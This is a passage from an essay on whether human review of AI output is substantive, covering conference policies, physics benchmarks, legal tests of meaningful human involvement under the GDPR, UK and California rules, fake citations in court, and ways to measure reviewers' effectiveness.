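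Whether a reviewer needs to understand the proof depends on what they are approving. They can rely on Lean and a careful reading of the statement to certify that the theorem is true, but not to decide whether the paper teaches mathematicians anything. Similarly, an auditor might confirm this year's pension figure by comparing it with an independent calculation. But an auditor who doesn't understand why the two agree won't know what to question next year if the company closes a factory.

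The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now ask authors to show that they understand their papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, people can use AI to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, and would then struggle to answer basic questions about their own work. For the 2027 conference, every paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. *Author Video Instructions* allows AI help with the slides and editing, but the presenter must be a listed author and should be visible. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

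A video is harder to fake than a signature, but an author could still rehearse a script that a model had written. Goldman's warning about well-coached witnesses applies here. A live conversation would probably be a better test, because a reviewer could ask what happens without one of the theorem's assumptions, but it would take much more of the reviewers' time. The organisers call their new rules experiments, and a useful result would be how often a bad video reveals that an author didn't understand the paper.

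### Right answers and right questions

Physicists have run into a different problem: the reviewer may be the one who is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from experts in theoretical physics. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right, at an average cost of under $3.

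The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they rechecked those answers and consulted the experts, they found that Astra had been right in every case and that the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors.

If the AI is better at the task than the reviewer, a disagreement is more likely to be the reviewer's mistake. Suppose an expert reviewer gets 10% of problems wrong and the AI gets 2% wrong, their mistakes are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They would disagree on about 12% of the problems, and the AI would be right in about 83% of those disagreements. If the reviewer rejected every answer that differed from their own, most of the rejected answers would be correct.

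Rechecking both solutions is much better, but it finds only errors that cause a disagreement. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have looked again.

Some of the other mistakes were easier to catch, even for someone who couldn't do the calculation. One problem concerned a four-dimensional spacetime, but two agents used formulas from a published paper on the five-dimensional case. In another, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related paper, although the question specified different data. A reviewer could have noticed either mistake by comparing the inputs with the question. For this reason, *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, requires both a correct final expression and a derivation that holds under the stated conditions. Some of its tasks change a condition from a published paper to test whether the model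 can identify which relations no longer apply.

It is harder to judge whether the question was worth asking. Chandra and colleagues point out that a well-defined calculation comes late in research, after physicists have built a theory and chosen a question to answer with it. In their experience, agents that have to propose new problems focus too much on details that people find uninteresting. They admit they can't quantify this and that other researchers may have found otherwise.

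A reviewer's knowledge of what the work is for may therefore matter more than their skill at doing it. An auditor could be much worse than an AI tool at actuarial calculations and still notice that the tool valued the pensions on the wrong date.

### The policing objection

Most AI output is prose, and no kernel can check whether a summary is fair. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper about policing, argue that human review of such output is often "conceptually incoherent". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

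1. A narrow tool, such as one that scores the risk of reoffending, gives the reviewer a number. The reviewer adds context that the tool lacks and doesn't have to check its workings.
2. A general-purpose model that summarises or assesses documents produces the analysis itself, which used to be the reviewer's job.
3. To find an error in the analysis, the reviewer must already know the correct one or work it out independently.
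4. A reviewer who already knows it doesn't need the AI, and one who works it out has done the job again.
5. So the AI saves labour only to the extent that people relax their review.

Suppose an officer has 200 pages of witness statements about a missing teenager, and an AI summary leaves out a neighbour's remark about an unfamiliar van. The officer can find the omission only by reading the statements, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

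Relins and Birks add that an AI's reasoning is a worse guide to its conclusions than a colleague's would be. They cite a study with nearly 77,000 participants in which methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have evidence about specific policing tasks.

### Checking without redoing

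Step 3 is false as a general claim. A reviewer can reject a wrong factorisation without knowing the right one, and Lean can reject a proof that its user could not have written. The rules don't require auditors to redo a specialist's work, but an auditor can still spot a discount rate that is half a percentage point too high.

But the claim is much more plausible for the documents Relins and Birks have in mind. A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, and people may not agree on what a good summary is. Relins and Birks also mention a 2025 study of AI-written code, in which outputs that passed automatic tests were often unfit for use. A reviewer may also have to read nearly all the source material to rule out an omission.

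An organisation can make checking easier by changing what it asks the AI to produce. In *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), a test of AI agents on physics research, each agent had to link the claims in its report to supporting files. An agent that couldn't finish a calculation was instructed to submit an auditable partial result rather than make up data.

Links like these help the auditor check what is in the report, but an audit firm could also make omissions easier to see. Instead of a half-page summary, the tool could return one line for every numbered clause in the contract. If the list for contract 27 jumped from clause 13 to clause 15, the auditor would notice the gap. If the tool described clause 14 as "delivery" and its heading was "Returns", a glance at the contract would be enough to catch the error. This would reduce the problem but not solve it, because the auditor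 could still miss a right to a refund in the middle of a clause headed "General".

### Letting effort follow risk

Reviewers could also accept step 5 and relax their review where errors matter least. Suppose a police force produces 1,000 AI summaries, and checking each against its sources takes 30 minutes, or 500 hours in total. If supervisors could pick out 100 summaries that contained 80% of the serious errors, they could check those in 50 hours. Many organisations would leave a fifth of the serious errors unchecked to save 90% of the time. But if serious errors were equally likely to be in any summary, the 100 they checked would contain only about 10% of them.

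Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can sort the summaries this way. A summary of an incident report may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor reads it to decide whether a child needs protection. They also argue that many minor uses of AI can together change what a police force knows and how it makes decisions, even if nobody would call any one of them high-stakes.

These are good points about policing, but they apply less to auditing. Auditors review documents mainly to form an opinion on the accounts, and materiality gives them a rough threshold for which errors matter. A police force could imitate this by approving each summary for a specific use, so that one approved for filing would need a second check before anyone based a decision about a child on it. But people would have to remember to ask for the second check, which is a lot to expect on a busy shift.

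### Help from other AI systems

AI can also help with the checking. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes using AI to verify research papers in Lean and gives instructions for other mathematicians. The AI may make many mistakes, but Lean rejects faulty proofs, so the mathematician can concentrate on whether the statement is right.

Without a proof checker, whether the auditor can check the second AI's report depends on what it says. If the AI reports that the summary of contract 27 leaves out clause 14, the auditor can open clause 14 and look, and a false alarm wastes a minute. If it reports that nothing is missing, the auditor has nothing in particular to look up and has to trust it much as Carla trusted her tool. An AI helper is therefore more useful for raising objections than for giving reassurance.

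TheoPhysEval is recent evidence that such objections can be valuable, since Astra's answers led experts to find errors in their own solutions. The STOC committee lets reviewers use language models to validate proofs, check previous work and understand technical points. It expects the models "to support, not replace, their judgment", and under the call for papers, reviewers are responsible for their reviews and decisions.

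An AI helper is much less useful to a reviewer if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the output. Suppose 5% of AI summaries omit something important, and a second model catches 80% of omissions. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, 1% of the summaries still have an undetected omission. But if half of the omissions come from a weakness that both models share, and the second model catches none of those and 80% of the rest, 3% do.

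Using another company's model should reduce this problem, but it may not remove it. When Chandra and colleagues cut off web access, three of their five agents, each using a different developer's model, made the same mistake on one problem, calculating lengths where they needed areas. A reviewer who went with the majority might have accepted the wrong answer. With web access, Astra got only one problem wrong, but the other four agents also failed to solve it, so they might have cast doubt on Astra's answer but couldn't have supplied the right one.

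Lean can accept a proof even when the paper and the formal statement share a misunderstanding. If one model writes both, it may misread a definition in both places and then correctly prove the wrong theorem. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort to translate mathematics into code, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A wrong definition could cause such damage if thousands of later theorems used it.

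Relins and Birks are right that an organisation cannot review AI output fully and keep all the savings from using it. But it can often have much of both, especially if it knows where errors are likely and asks for output that people can check. Their objection is strongest for long documents where a missing sentence could matter and nobody can guess which one.

### More text than anyone can judge

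Even a cheap check takes some time, and AI can multiply the number of things to check. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that substantive review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewers' available time. An auditor with 20 hours who needs 30 minutes for each summary can review 40. If the tool produces 400, the auditor can review one in ten properly or give each of them three minutes.

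There is some evidence that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less likely to be valid. Naito also reports that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that probably don't exist, even though the reviewers could have looked them up.

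Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while. If the total review work grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling capacity delays a shortage by only about 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Naito therefore prefers to limit how much work enters review by capping things that are easy to count, such as pages and patent claims. Having people judge the content first would use up the time that the limit was meant to protect, and having an AI judge it would bring back the risk of AI errors.

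STOC fits the argument fairly well. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and its organisers limited authors to five papers each for 2027. Its public list still shows 1,665 submissions, or about 17 for each of the 99 committee members. A limit per author can't hold down the total if many more authors submit.

Naito's model is theoretical, and he describes the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis. Review work can't grow by 30% a year forever, and better tools could keep reducing the time each check takes. He also excludes work that a machine can verify and fields where the institution controls how much work arrives.

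An audit firm has some of that control, since it decides how many AI summaries to produce. It can produce only as many as its staff can check, or produce more and say which ones were not checked. The auditor with 20 hours could sign for the 40 summaries they had compared with the contracts and mark the other 360 as unreviewed. An inspector could then tell which summaries had been checked, unlike in a file where all 400 were signed.

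## Authority to change the result, and the legal tests of human involvement

An auditor can mark 360 of 400 summaries as unreviewed only if the firm allows it. If the software won't close the file until all 400 are signed, the auditor will probably sign them all.

Suppose an auditor reads contract 27, finds the refund clause and reports that the summary leaves it out, but her manager files the summary unchanged. She judged the summary correctly but had no power to change the result, which Sterz and colleagues call causal power. Her review could still be useful as advice. In that case the manager is the real reviewer, and the approval is substantive only if the manager properly considers her objection.

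### Formal and practical authority

A reviewer has formal authority if the organisation's rules let them reject or change the work, and practical authority if they could actually do so on an ordinary working day. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical AI system that sorts students' requests for support. A member of staff sees a summary of each request and can approve, edit or refer it. Formally, they can disagree with the system every time, but they may have dozens of cases waiting and no access to the student's original message.

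The time needed to reject an output can matter as much as the time needed to read it. Suppose an auditor has eight hours to review 40 summaries, and comparing each with its contract takes ten minutes, which leaves 80 minutes. If approving takes one click but rejecting requires a 20-minute form, the auditor has formal authority to reject all 40 summaries but time to reject only four. If six are wrong, the auditor must work late or approve two of them.

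Reviewers also need to know that disagreeing won't get them into trouble. According to Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, advises that operators should be able to act independently without fear of repercussions. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, took the same view in a post that Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) discusses.

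Even a mild penalty can distort decisions. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that a summary is wrong. Their manager complains about every needless rejection, but only one missed error in 20 is traced back to the reviewer. Rejecting the summary carries a 40% chance of a complaint, while approving it carries a 3% chance of blame (0.6 × 0.05). A reviewer who mainly wants to avoid complaints and blame will approve the summary, even though they think it is probably wrong.

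The EDPS's *TechDispatch on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists the assumption that reviewers have enough authority among the common misconceptions about oversight. In a follow-up checklist from May 2026, the EDPS asks whether operators have authority to override, suspend or disregard the system's output, according to DLA Piper. An organisation could answer yes because its manual gives them that authority. But the EDPS (2026) also warns that how well oversight works depends on how an organisation designs and implements it in practice.

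### Token involvement under the GDPR

Courts and regulators have had to decide when a person's involvement is real, mostly in disputes about loans, jobs and other decisions about individuals. Their rules don't cover the summary of contract 27, which is about a company's sales, but they address much the same question.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

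The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves companies a loophole, since they could pay somebody to click "approve" at the end. The European regulators' guidelines, last revised in February 2018, are meant to prevent this. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD, explains that under these guidelines a company can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Somebody who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result doesn't count. The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data.

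The Dutch regulator's July 2025 guidance adds that reviewers must consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant for missing three payments, and she missed them because she was in hospital. A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs could check its work perfectly and still not learn why she missed the payments.

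### When the decision happens before the reviewer arrives

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score, and it refused to give the details. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The EU Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection. The bank usually couldn't explain the score, and the bureau, which could, would have escaped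 Article 22 by saying it hadn't decided anything.

Under this ruling, a reviewer's job title and formal authority are not enough to establish human involvement. A bank employee may be well trained and free to approve any loan, but if they reject everyone with a low score, the score determines the outcome before they review the application.

The court didn't say what counts as "strongly", and a high rate of agreement isn't enough to decide this. A bank employee who investigated every applicant's finances might, like Anna, agree nearly every time. To tell such an employee from a rubber-stamper, a court would need to know what else the employee considered and whether it could have changed their mind.

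### Two people in Kraków

Uber accused four drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts after its software flagged them. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* describes the first ruling, in 2021. Uber told the court that employees on its risk team had investigated the flagged drivers using internal protocols and their own experience, and that two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

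The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view of three of the drivers on 4 April 2023. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber hadn't explained how its employees had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had failed to show that the work of its risk team in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

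The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, and the court thought this made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible.

The appeal court's approach seems better because it asked what people had done in these particular cases, whereas the first court accepted a description of how the process was supposed to work. Audit inspectors likewise refuse to treat a firm's manual as evidence of what its auditors did. Requiring two employees to agree also doesn't help much if both look only at the software's fraud signal.

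An interview is better evidence because the driver might provide information the software didn't have, such as that somebody else was using his account. It isn't conclusive, since an employee could hold the interview after making up their mind, but at least the driver had a chance to change the result.

A driver whose case gets a genuine review, as the fourth driver's did, may learn less about the algorithm than one whose case gets none. This is because the court, which ruled on several cases against Uber and another ride company, Ola, that day, held that the right to an explanation of automated decision-making covers only decisions that fall under Article 22. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this narrow reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision.

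In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations, after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator, attributes the violation to the complete absence of human intervention when Uber blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. Reuters' *Data Protection Authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations. Uber has appealed, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, and there is no final judgment. The fine gives companies a strong reason to involve a person in such decisions, but it offers little guidance on how much involvement is enough, because the case was about having none.

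### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it was made with "no meaningful human involvement". According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general ban that had exceptions with a more permissive system of safeguards.

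The Act doesn't define "meaningful", except that people must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, fills in much of the rest. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can have an actual impact on the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
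- have discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The ICO expects this for every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, since the designers finish their work long before the system assesses a particular person. By this test, nobody is meaningfully involved in classifying each contract in the FRC's revenue example. The same is true of most prescriptions in the last stage of Utah's acne pilot, when a doctor reviews a weekly sample. Either system could still be a good idea, but its defenders have to rely on the quality of the testing.

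The guidance is still a draft. The ICO published it for consultation on 31 March 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still describes the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The Act lets the government declare, with Parliament's approval, that human involvement in certain kinds of cases is or isn't meaningful, so a review could become legally meaningful without the reviewer doing anything differently.

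The test for the intelligence services is much looser. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it. Carla would easily pass this test even though she didn't open the summaries, because she had the opportunity to reject them.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment, shows how the main test works in practice. Most employers told the ICO that, because hiring managers reviewed the scores, their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In one case, a tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review every candidate but concentrated on the green ones and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classed these rejections as solely automated.

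So the same manager, with the same authority and training, can exercise judgment on one candidate and rubber-stamp the AI's output on the next. Anyone who interviewed only the successful candidates about the process would get the wrong impression, because theirs were the applications that somebody had read.

The ICO says these employers can either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or admit that the decisions are automated and apply the Act's safeguards. Those include telling candidates about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention. Admitting the automation is more honest than conducting a review that is only a formality, and Carla's firm could do much the same.

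Employers elsewhere in Europe may soon have to answer similar questions. European regulators have chosen automated recruitment decisions for their joint enforcement action in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

### California and the EU AI Act

California's privacy rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool falls outside them if its use meets the definition of human involvement quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025). The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* calls this exception a carve-out. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until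 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

Unlike the intelligence services' test, California's requires the reviewer to do the analysis, not just have the opportunity to do it. But it doesn't separately require that the analysis ever affect the result, so a reviewer could read everything carefully and still follow the tool whenever in doubt.

The GDPR, the UK Act and the California rules are stricter when no person is involved, which gives companies a reason to claim that someone is. The EU AI Act instead makes oversight a duty. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which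 the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the output. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* notes that the overseers also need competence, training and authority.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July delayed it until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to VdA.

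Being aware of automation bias may not help overseers notice what the system misses, since training didn't help people do so in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues. Article 14 mostly covers what overseers must be able to do, and an overseer who can override the system may still never look closely enough to find a reason to.

| Test | Status in December 2026 | Knowledge | Information considered | Authority | Actual effect |
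|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the European guidelines | In force | Competence to change the decision | All relevant data | To change the decision | Actual influence on the result |
| SCHUFA ruling | Binding interpretation of Article 22 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Formal authority isn't enough | The score is the decision if others draw strongly on it |
| Amsterdam appeal ruling on Uber | Decided in 2023 | Not the deciding issue | The driver's own account was important evidence | Not the deciding issue | The company must explain how people influenced the decision |
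| UK Article 22A, with the ICO's criteria | Act in force, guidance in draft | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | The relevant data and factors | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Possible impact before the decision applies, in every case |
| California | In force, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 | How to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | To make or change the decision | No separate requirement |
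| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not yet applicable | Capacities, limitations and automation bias | The output, which the overseer must be able to interpret | To disregard, override, reverse or stop | Must be possible |

None of these tests measures how many errors the reviewer catches. The tests in the European guidelines and the SCHUFA ruling come closest, because they depend on whether the person influences the result. But Ben also influences results, by rejecting one summary in five at random. If nobody asked him for his reasons, a court that saw his rejections might well conclude that he was meaningfully involved.

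### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

Lawyers have fewer excuses than an overloaded hiring manager, because they can usually look up a case in a few minutes and nobody can make them submit a document they know to be false. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two sets of lawyers in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In the first case, a housing dispute, a barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. In the second, a claim for about £89 million against a bank, the lawyers had cited 45 authorities, of which 18 didn't exist. Many of the others didn't contain the quotations attributed to them or support the arguments they were cited for.

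The barrister denied using AI improperly, but the court concluded that she had either deliberately included fake citations or used generative AI. In the bank case, the solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI. Emil made the same mistake when he relied on Farah, although Farah had at least read the contracts.

The judges said lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. The court compared this to relying on a trainee's work, so it didn't need a new rule for AI. It referred the lawyers involved to their regulators and listed other possible sanctions, including costs orders, contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

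Checking that a cited case exists is easy. In the bank case, that check would have exposed the 18 of 45 citations whose cases did not exist, but not the citations to real cases that were irrelevant. A lawyer has to read the judgments to find those. Neither check would reveal that the AI had missed a case that went against the client.

### Can people do the overseeing?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that better definitions of human involvement will help. He surveyed 41 policies and argued, in effect:

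1. Governments justify the use of risky algorithms by requiring people to oversee them.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often don't improve the result.
3. So the requirement gives false reassurance and makes flawed algorithms look legitimate.

Green adds that requiring human oversight lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility, since they can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. He would make an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could adopt the system only after the public had a chance to review the justification and evidence.

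The ICO's recruitment findings support Green. Employers sincerely believed that their managers were reviewing candidates, so they skipped the safeguards for automated decisions. If they had known that nobody was really reading the red candidates' applications, some might have been more careful about the scores.

One reply is that the second premise is too general. People are bad at detecting some errors under some conditions, but the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong suggestions much better than the least experienced. Similarly, an auditor with the contract open has a better chance of catching an error than one without it. Green could accept this and ask the agency to prove that its reviewers work under the better conditions. That is a fair request, but few organisations seem able to meet it.

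A reviewer can do more than detect errors. Uber's interview gave one driver a chance to explain himself, which has some value even if it rarely changes the outcome. This supports human oversight as a matter of fairness, but it doesn't help an organisation that relies on the reviewer to protect against mistakes.

Courts can also use the tests to reject sham oversight, as they did for three of the Uber drivers. But the drivers had to go to court twice, and most people never find out how closely anyone read their file. Green seems right that an organisation should have to produce evidence before it relies on the review, rather than leaving the people it harms to prove that the review was empty.

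### Who gets the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that in complex automated systems a person, such as a reviewer, can take the blame for what happened even if they had little control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which people put much of the blame on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The light only showed that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators were in charge of the reactor but didn't have the information they needed.

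An auditor who has three minutes for each of 400 summaries could easily end up in this position. If a missing refund clause causes a scandal, investigators will find the auditor's signature next to contract 27, but they are less likely to find the name of whoever set the three-minute limit.

Somebody still has to answer for the work, and some of the experiments on accountability suggest that the threat of blame can make reviewers more careful. Elish's argument doesn't excuse everyone who signs. The lawyers in *Ayinde* had the time, the sources and the authority to remove the false citations, so blaming them was fair. Blaming the auditor would be much less fair if the firm had refused her requests for more time, but fairer if she had never asked, or had signed a statement that she had read all 400 contracts.

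As well as dealing with the individual lawyers, the judges in *Ayinde* called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical and effective measures against the misuse of AI, and warned that in future cases the court would ask whether they had done so.

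## How to tell from outside whether a review was substantive

A review is substantive if the reviewer would have rejected the work had it been wrong, but nobody can observe that directly when the work was right. An outsider can see how often reviewers approve, how long they take, what they correct and what they write down, though most of these signs are weaker evidence than they seem. The best evidence usually comes from deliberately giving reviewers some wrong work and checking whether they reject it.

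### Approval rates

Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 contract summaries, 20 of which are seriously wrong, and three reviewers are each assigned the whole batch. The first approves everything without reading it. The second rejects 20 summaries at random. The third compares the summaries with the contracts, catches 16 of the 20 wrong ones and raises no false alarms.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Errors caught | Detection rate | Errors remaining |
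|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads nothing | 100% | 0 | 0% | 20 |
| Rejects 20 at random | 98% | 0.4 on average | 2% | 19.6 on average |
| Compares summaries with contracts | 98.4% | 16 | 80% | 4 |

The approval rates are all within two percentage points of each other, and the reviewer who rejects at random looks the strictest. The detection rate, which is the share of the errors present that the reviewer catches, separates the careful reviewer from the other two. It also determines how many errors get through:

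errors remaining = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

For the careful reviewer, this is 2% × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4% of the batch, or four summaries. The formula assumes that someone properly fixes the summaries the reviewer rejects.

An approval rate is more useful if the error rate is known. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of outputs they reject, so the share of errors they catch is at most the rejection rate divided by the error rate. If 20% of the outputs were wrong and a reviewer rejected 5%, the reviewer caught at most a quarter of the errors. But if 2% were wrong, a reviewer who rejected 5% could have caught anywhere from none to all of the errors.

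### Risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate a domestic violence victim's risk of further abuse. An officer enters the victim's answers to a series of questions, and the software produces a risk score. Police can overrule the score, but officials say officers accept it about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* mentions a 2014 study with the same figure.

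Accepting 95% of the scores would be ideal if 5% were wrong and the officers changed exactly those, but there is some reason to doubt this happened. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. However, the review covered only cases that ended in a killing, and we can't tell from the count how often an officer had seen a warning sign that the questionnaire missed. Somebody would have to read the 55 files to judge the officers.

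The rules for overruling VioGén also affect the figure. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, writes that officers may raise a score but never lower it, so an officer who thinks a score is too high has to accept it and will appear to agree. Officers who disagree have to write an additional report. Much of his evidence comes from an audit by Eticas, which studied VioGén from outside after its offer of an internal audit came to nothing. The government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), so officers may behave differently now.

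Prisons in Catalonia use a score called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, the risk that inmates will reoffend. About a hundred staff act as validators and decide whether the score fits the information about the inmate. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes an official as saying that the validators' result matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more".

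This agreement is not a sign that the scores are right. *Informe Tiresias* (2024), Dribia Data Research's audit of the algorithm, found that the full version of RisCanvi had rated 72% of the inmates who later returned to prison for a violent offence as low or medium risk. The agreement isn't proof of rubber-stamping either, because only about 7% of the inmates in the data reoffended violently, and a careful psychologist might also have rated many of these reoffenders as low or medium risk.

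Checking the scores against what happened later is also slow. RisCanvi's developers count returns to prison within five years of release, so a prison director can't use that count to tell whether the validators are paying attention this month. Even after five years, a return to prison doesn't settle whether someone reoffended. Singh and Castillo (2026) point out in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that some people return for a crime they committed before their first sentence.

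### Time per item

In 2023, ProPublica reported on how doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, rejected claims. Software flagged treatments that didn't match an approved diagnosis, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, compared with about 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

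One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if the doctor had done nothing else for eight hours every working day, that would have left less than ten seconds for each claim, so the conclusion that the reviews were very short doesn't depend on how Cigna measured the 1.2 seconds.

Cigna (2023) blamed "media misrepresentations". In a fuller reply, Cigna says the software simply matches codes and uses no AI. The process covers claims for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that patients have already received, and Cigna automatically pays 94% of these claims. Medical directors review claims whose codes don't match, and the patient's doctor can resubmit a claim with a different diagnosis code.

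Even if all of this is true, it doesn't make a 1.2-second review substantive. A doctor may be able to confirm in a second that two codes don't match, but the software had already established that. To add anything, the doctor would have to look for a medical reason that the codes didn't capture. ProPublica describes a patient who appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test until an outside doctor found the test justified. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal such denials, so few appeals wouldn't be good evidence that the denials were right.

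The courts don't seem to have settled the matter. A judge let part of a class action against Cigna proceed in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. The docket in Georgetown Law's *Kisting-Leung et al. v. Cigna Corporation et al* shows that the case was dismissed in August 2026, a day after a joint stipulation.

Review times are less informative when they are less extreme, and averages can mislead. An auditor who spends ten seconds on each of 36 summaries and half an hour on each of the other four averages about three minutes. The auditor may have sensibly concentrated on the risky contracts, or may have lost interest after the fourth. A log of which contracts the auditor opened would help more. If the auditor never opened contract 27, the approval of its summary can't rest on a comparison with the contract.

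A change in review times also needs a comparison group. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 software developers before and after their projects adopted AI agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, all possible signs of rubber-stamping, but so did the reviews of 228 developers on projects without agents, so the agents probably weren't the cause.

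### Corrections

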